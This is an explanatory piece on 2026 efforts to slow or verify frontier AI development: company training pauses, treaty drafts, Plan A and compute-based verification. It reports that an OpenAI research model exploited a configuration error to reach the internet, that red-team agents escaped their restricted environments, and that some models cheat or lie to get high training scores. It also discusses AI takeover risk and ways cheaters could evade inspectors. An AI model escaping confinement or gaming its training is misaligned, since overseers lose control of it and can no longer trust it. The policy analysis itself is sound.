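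The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the restrictions could strain the improved relationship. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. None of the aims that Bessent listed would limit development. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful in a race, because a government whose rival had told it about a rogue AI system would be less likely to mistake the system's actions for an attack.

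### What one company will do alone

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

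OpenAI's pause in September went further and covered the training of its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

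These pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work when it loses control of its own systems. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down for the sake of everyone else. An escaped agent can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the company has its own reasons to repair its defences. A rival that kept working during the pause would also not have gained much. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 6% in 11 days.

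OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume frontier AI training. It also told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards earlier in the year, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival asked to match a pause would want better evidence that the pause was real and would last as long as promised.

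Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a company or country uses its advantage to spend more time on safety without falling behind. The extra time can't exceed the lead, so a developer that is three months ahead and needs a year to make its next model safe could do only a quarter of the work this way. The developer could also drop out of the race, but the companies that continue would still pose the danger. All the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so nobody has tested whether a developer would give up its position.

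### The case for slowing down now

Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking personally, argued in the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that AI development should probably slow down immediately. He thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He expects the actual chance to be lower because people will take some precautions, but still exceptionally high. He sees some risk within six to 12 months.

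Christiano points out that some models cheat or lie to get high scores in training, and that they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise this. He considers the available fixes promising but incomplete, so he wants AI development to slow down until companies and governments have the security and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most.

Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports his number. But the argument doesn't depend on a number as high as 50%, because Winter and Bullock's warning about building institutions applies here too: a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably be too late. Starting early would also make the first mistakes easier to correct, because they would be made in pacing today's models rather than an ASI.

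Carlsmith is more cautious about particular policies but also wants to "build the brakes", so that people can slow down if they find that safety requires it. He is more optimistic about companies within one country, where a government can impose the same rule on all of them. This removes Dasdan's last condition, the difficulty of enforcement, at least for those companies. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that an AI system met clear safety standards. He thinks restraint between countries is much harder, but that even limited or temporary success would help.

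### The case against

Slowing down would delay the benefits of AI, some of which may be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe ASI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average. On these figures, the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than 0.075 points. If ASI would prevent every death, that threshold would rise to 0.75 points.

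A supporter of slowing down could accept either figure if people used the year well. Carlsmith points out that a complete halt might also block the safety research that the delay is meant to allow. A partial slowdown avoids this, but somebody has to decide which experiments count as safety research, and many safety experiments also make models more capable. The economic cost of a pause in training may be smaller than it first appears, because businesses are still learning to use existing models and would keep benefiting from them.

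Progress could also jump when a slowdown ends. Suppose developers stop training larger models for a year while hardware improves and investment grows at the rates Genewein and colleagues give. They would then have 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times as much computation and could train a much stronger model in one step. Society would have less experience with intermediate models than without the pause. A slowdown that also limited the supply of chips would avoid this but would be harder to arrange.

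Many opponents of a pause worry most about losing the lead. If American companies were six months ahead and stopped alone for a year, they would end the year six months behind. Carlsmith takes this seriously and warns against unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments. He also worries that enforcing restraint worldwide could concentrate power in the hands of the enforcer. A bad agreement might therefore reduce the risk from AI systems but increase the risk of people abusing that power.

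The Trump administration rejects international limits on AI but has been willing to restrict particular models. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called almost completely good, although he added that "we have to be careful". His administration suspended Claude Fable 5 and, according to Fortune, made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These decisions, made with few published rules, determined who could use a finished model. They did not limit what a company could train, and gave other countries no reason to hold back.

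Some members of Congress want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Republicans lost ground in that month's elections, which may put more pressure on the administration's position. But a president who opposes a limit is unlikely to negotiate one abroad.

### Deterrence without agreement

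States might restrain one another without agreeing to anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. This threat makes racing less attractive, because a country has little to gain from starting a project it expects rivals to destroy.

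In the stag hunt example, a country that holds back while its rival races ends up 47 points worse off than under mutual restraint. If sabotage would reliably stop the rival but the country would lose 10 points through retaliation, sabotage is worthwhile once the country sees more than a 21% chance that the rival is about to win. A country that attacked at exactly that level of suspicion would be wrong almost four times out of five. A mistaken attack between nuclear powers could start the kind of catastrophe that deterrence is meant to prevent.

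The threat therefore depends on seeing a rival's progress accurately. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but they cannot show whether it is training an ASI or serving customers. If better algorithms triple efficiency every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 4,000 in three years, and a government could hide it in an ordinary data centre. The decisive advance might also be an idea that leaves no visible trace until a company uses it.

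Sabotage also has to happen before the rival's lead becomes too great. A country with much better AI could use it to find the intruders in its networks and repair the flaws they exploited. Once a model exists, destroying the computers that trained it may achieve little, because copies can run elsewhere. Deterrence therefore works better against a large, slow and visible project than against a sudden advance made in secret.

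The knowledge that makes the threat credible could also speed up the race. A government that watches its rival closely enough to know when to attack will also know when the two are nearly level, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts they will be least careful. Carlsmith mentions a cooperative version in which states deliberately build data centres that can be attacked if cooperation breaks down. The states would first have to agree where to build them, and each would need to be confident that the other had no hidden ones.

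## Treaties that limit development, and how compliance would be checked

Deterrence and voluntary restraint both depend on one government knowing what another is doing. A treaty could oblige each side to declare its computers and admit inspectors, which would make compliance much easier to verify than it is through spying alone. Two groups have worked out such treaties in detail. Both want the United States and China to lead, but one group would halt progress towards ASI and the other would let it continue slowly.

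### The agreement to prevent premature superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a fifteen-article treaty to halt development toward superintelligence. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved training methods, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

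The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

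Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to register the locations and serial numbers of these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared set could reach the monitored range but would find the banned range impractical.

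The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computation. Governments would ban or control work on more efficient training of general AI, on training across scattered chips, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, which seems few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. The United States has restricted nuclear research since 1946, but a few programmers might test a new learning method on ordinary computers, without needing a material like the uranium used in a bomb. Scher and colleagues concede that such small projects would be hard to detect.

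A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. Approval would require consensus in an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against them. Even under that stronger rule, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Both countries would also keep using their own satellites and spies, and if one vetoed an inspection, the other would at least know where to direct them.

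If a country seemed to be building ASI, members could impose sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to publish their reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at ASI, so a member could claim a right to attack a data centre over a training run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the council that reviews it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

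A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A country that wanted to race would probably refuse to do this. After withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its weapons program.

The treaty has no end date, and the halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have succeeded consistently for years, experts agree on methods that would work for ASI, governments have strong controls against misuse and theft, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. But the researchers' success would have been with weaker models, so someone would still have to judge whether it carries over to an untested ASI.

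### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival design in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents a scenario called "Plan A", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

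*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which means frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, adds that data centres serving customers would stay private.

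Kokotajlo expects openness to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. Other companies would also catch up, leaving several comparable developers in several countries instead of one with an overwhelming lead. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which would give both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

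The rules would prohibit the rapid acceleration that could follow if AI took over AI research. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at systems that outperform top human experts, and the pause could last indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Life would still change quickly in this scenario, with the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by 2036–37. Governments would limit growth by capping and trading computing capacity.

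A deal that collapsed after several years could leave the world worse off than no deal, because rivals would resume the race with far more computing power, which Kokotajlo says might be ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A would therefore let countries destroy the capacity built since the deal if it collapsed. Each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

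This would reverse the growth in hardware but not in knowledge, since everyone would already have read the published algorithms. If algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, then after a decade the chips that existed before the deal could do work that would originally have needed about 58 times as many. An economy in which few people worked would depend heavily on the new data centres. Destroying them would be a catastrophe for their owner, so the threat should discourage cheating, but it would also make a false alarm very dangerous.

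Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, and therefore much of the case for a pause.

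### Whether development should continue

| | Agreement to prevent ASI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops, with no runs above 10²⁴ operations | Resumes at a limited pace after a pause |
| Research on better AI | Governments ban or control it | Frontier companies must publish it |
| Who regulates | A council led by the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check |
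| If the deal fails | A departing member gives up its clusters or risks attack | Rivals destroy the computing built since the deal |
| End | No date, possibly decades | Superintelligence in about 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

Under the agreement, a researcher could be punished for publishing a much better training method, whereas Plan A would forbid a frontier company from keeping such a method secret.

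This stems from a disagreement about whether people can solve alignment without more capable AI. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers would manage it in a decade. He would develop honest AI systems at the level of top experts and run vast numbers of them as alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research an "irresponsible gamble", because early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trying to. Finding out whether expert-level systems would do this work honestly requires building some, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

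They also disagree about the politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

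A halt is simpler to check than Plan A, because any large training run breaks it. Plan A's inspectors would have to distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, although rivals could help by reading the published code. But a halt gives violators more time. Kokotajlo expects a small secret project to fall behind legal projects that keep advancing, but if those projects have stopped, the secret one can take years and still end up in the lead.

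### What chips, power and buildings reveal

Physical verification starts with finding the chips. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, and identify which methods would help find the clusters.

| Chips as powerful as an H100 | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Most useful ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
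| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Sales records, owners' declarations, undercover operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, owners' declarations, undercover operations |

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can photograph the large transmission lines this requires and measure the heat the site gives off. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be visible too. It could also hide the chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has the power supply, so inspectors would have to visit smelters.

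Smaller sites would be harder to find. Kokotajlo says about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% could still be enough to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China by 2025. A secret project with 1,000 of these could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, about 31 times the limit.

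New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip and track it to a declared data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which it would also have to open to inspectors. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

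### What records of computation can show

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to know what they are being used for. Monthly visits would achieve little at a site that can break the limit in three hours, so the agreement provides for continuous monitoring. Inspectors can get some clues from power use, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Slower cables could therefore let a data centre serve customers while making large training runs impractical.

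Operators would also declare their workloads, and inspectors could run some of them again to see whether the results matched. Suppose that a share f of the declared work is false and inspectors repeat k randomly chosen pieces. Their chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the logged work is false, inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces of it have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. The method works only if the log accounts for everything the chips did, so inspectors would have to compare it with an independent record of how heavily the chips were used. If the log leaves out 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre, those 1,000 chips could reach the banned level of computation in 12 days.

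In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers of verification. One layer is security features inside the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three are measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were unrelated, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. But an undeclared site would have no inspectors' devices on its chips, and a cheat could disable or avoid the built-in features. That would leave only the three layers that rely on people, which together would miss one violation in eight under the same assumptions.

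Running an existing model is the hardest activity to police, because a model improving algorithms looks much like one writing code for a customer. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little because models then did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. That has changed, since Claude now leads some of Anthropic's AI research. If the agreement came into force now, it would leave such models running, and inspectors would have to read or sample their work to tell whether they were doing forbidden research. Inspectors would then face the same privacy and volume problems as outside evaluators.

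Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to the model attempting tasks, as it would for customers. Developers are also moving computation from training to use, which already weakens legal thresholds on training compute. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this shift could also reduce the need for power-hungry data centres, which would make a secret project harder to find.

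### What exists and what would take years

Governments already have satellites, electricity records, customs officers and inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could start monitoring the largest data centres on the first day of an agreement, sites with more than 1,000 chips within ten days, and sites with more than 100 chips within about 100 days. This schedule assumes governments have prepared for months and want the search to succeed.

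Security features inside chips are much less advanced. They could report a chip's location and use, or let a foreign government switch it off, which would remove much of the need for resident inspectors. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because a state with skilled engineers could probably tamper with them. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that features that could withstand covert tampering by states would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. Manufacturers would then need time to make enough new chips, and retrofitting old ones might take another year or two. Scher and colleagues found no significant progress by late 2025.

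Plan A depends more heavily on such equipment, because it lets training continue and needs kill switches that work. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially, and then perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than time and trust. A kill switch would be useless if the data centre's owner could disable it. Hackers who could trigger the switches might also shut down a country's data centres even though it had complied with the treaty.

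Until verification technology is ready, a treaty would have to rely on resident inspectors, slow cables and switched-off machines. The agreement requires owners to turn off chips when nobody can verify what they are doing. This is technically simple, but it would be disruptive for a country that used those chips in hospitals or banks.

### How often a limit would have to fall

Physical checks should remain useful for longer than capability tests because they do not depend on understanding the AI. Inspectors can establish that a building contains 5,000 chips without human scores for comparison or expert judges, and a model cannot lower the count by performing badly on a test. Capable agents might tamper with electronic sensors, so physical seals and in-person visits would remain useful. However, what a given number of chips can achieve will change over time.

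The same gains in algorithmic efficiency that outdate a legal threshold on training compute would outdate a treaty limit. If negotiators can tolerate a limit that is wrong by a factor of m, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, they have to lower it every

ln m / ln g years

If they can tolerate a factor of 2, they have to halve the limit about every eight months when the yearly gain, g, is 3, and about every five months when g is 6. If restrictions on research slowed the gain to a factor of 1.2 a year, they could wait almost four years before halving it. This is the strongest reason for restricting research, since without restrictions the limit might soon be too low to reduce further. When g is 3, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years, and the treaty would then have to ban work that takes a week on 16 chips. A 16-chip limit, lowered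 at the same rate, would reach a single chip in two and a half years.

After that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of normal progress. The agreement lets the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

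A contributor to the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that Plan A does not stop research that might find a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm. Defenders reply that the plan would slow algorithmic progress too, and that most new methods help much only with a great deal of computing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some evidence for the second point. Replacing an older architecture with the transformer had the same effect as using about 6 times as much computation in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷. If most improvements follow this pattern, a small hidden cluster would gain less from them than figures from frontier training runs suggest. However, these runs were far smaller than anything a treaty would cover, and a new method might behave differently.

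Dispersed hardware would also weaken the limits. Sixty-seven people could each own 15 H100s without having to register them, and together they would have over 1,000. The agreement forbids them to combine the chips for banned training, which would be inefficient over ordinary internet connections today. It also bans research into making training over slow connections more efficient, because a good method would make even a complete list of data centres much less useful.

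### An inspection agency

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing. This body could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. They also suggested a joint government project, or an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. None of the three existed in late 2026.

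The IAEA cannot force anyone to comply. It can report a violation, but its members have to decide what to do, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action there. Still, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been, though four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. That is a partial success in controlling nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider even one failure unacceptable for ASI because they believe a single ASI anywhere would threaten everyone.

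An AI agency would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which aims to detect the diversion of weapons-grade plutonium within about a month. A large data centre could exceed the agreement's training limit in an afternoon. Because the limit is low, the first illegal run would probably not produce an ASI and could serve as a warning. But the resulting model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A developer could put copies on a few drives before inspectors arrived, and the inspectors could never be sure they had found them all.

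Companies and armed forces would worry about their secrets, so the agreement would keep sensitive data on site, log every access, forbid inspectors to remove storage devices, and use more automated checks at military facilities. These are sensible precautions against theft by individual inspectors, but they are less reassuring for other countries, because the agency would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. A French company, for example, would have to trust both governments with its secrets. Plan A avoids much of this problem by publishing frontier research, but this risks also publishing methods that criminals or a secret project could use.

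The agency and its council would also have great power. Two governments would decide which research was legal and could monitor people who used to do the research they banned. Scher and colleagues reply that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control ASI, which would be a far worse concentration of power. This argument is strong if ASI is close and someone can control it. But the surveillance powers could still do harm, particularly in a country where courts cannot restrain the government, and a halt of several decades would give officials plenty of time to start using them for other purposes.

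Under Plan A, each country would supervise its own companies and let the others verify the results, much as Washington and Moscow checked each other's missiles under their arms treaties. With no global regulator, power would be spread between countries, but not necessarily within them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government convinced of the danger would be unlikely to leave superintelligence to private AI companies and might take them over. If it did, the plan's several independent developers could become one state project in each country.

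### A joint development project

Governments could also build advanced AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on that idea by proposing an international organisation that would hold most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. Its decision-making would initially resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries, including France and West Germany, put coal and steel, two industries needed for war, under a common authority in the 1950s.

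A joint project would remove the race between its members and leave inspectors with only a few sites to watch. Members would still need the rest of the verification system to check that nobody, including other members, was running a secret project elsewhere. The joint project could even help a member cheat, since its scientists would go home knowing the most advanced methods in the world. If that member left and had a hidden computing cluster, it could use those methods in its own project without having to catch up first.

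A consortium meant to keep dangerous methods from spreading would have to do much of its work in secret. Supporters often speak of a "CERN for AI", but CERN, the European physics laboratory, publishes its results and does no military work. The consortium's secrecy would leave voters dependent on a few officials to tell them what the most powerful AI in the world could do and whose instructions it followed. Defenders could answer that several governments would have to approve each important decision, a stronger check than a private company faces. That check would be weaker if the members agreed to use the system against everyone else, or if one of them secretly influenced the system's training.

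Plan A rejects a single project for this reason and prefers several developers whose published work rivals can examine. Scher and colleagues would allow a globally monitored project only after the conditions for ending the halt had been met. Until then, they think a joint project would create the same danger as a national one, because cooperation between governments does not make a misaligned system safe.

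In 1946 the United States proposed joint control of nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. In AI, too, the leading country would probably want verification in place before it gave up its advantage, and its rivals would probably want it to do so before they let inspectors into their laboratories.

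A staged agreement could require less trust at the start. Scher and colleagues outline one that begins with joint declarations and research on verification, continues with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and imposes limits only later. Both countries could test inspection methods before depending on them. But the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate. If talks on AI began in 2027 and took as long, they would end in 2036, six years after superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's no-deal scenario.
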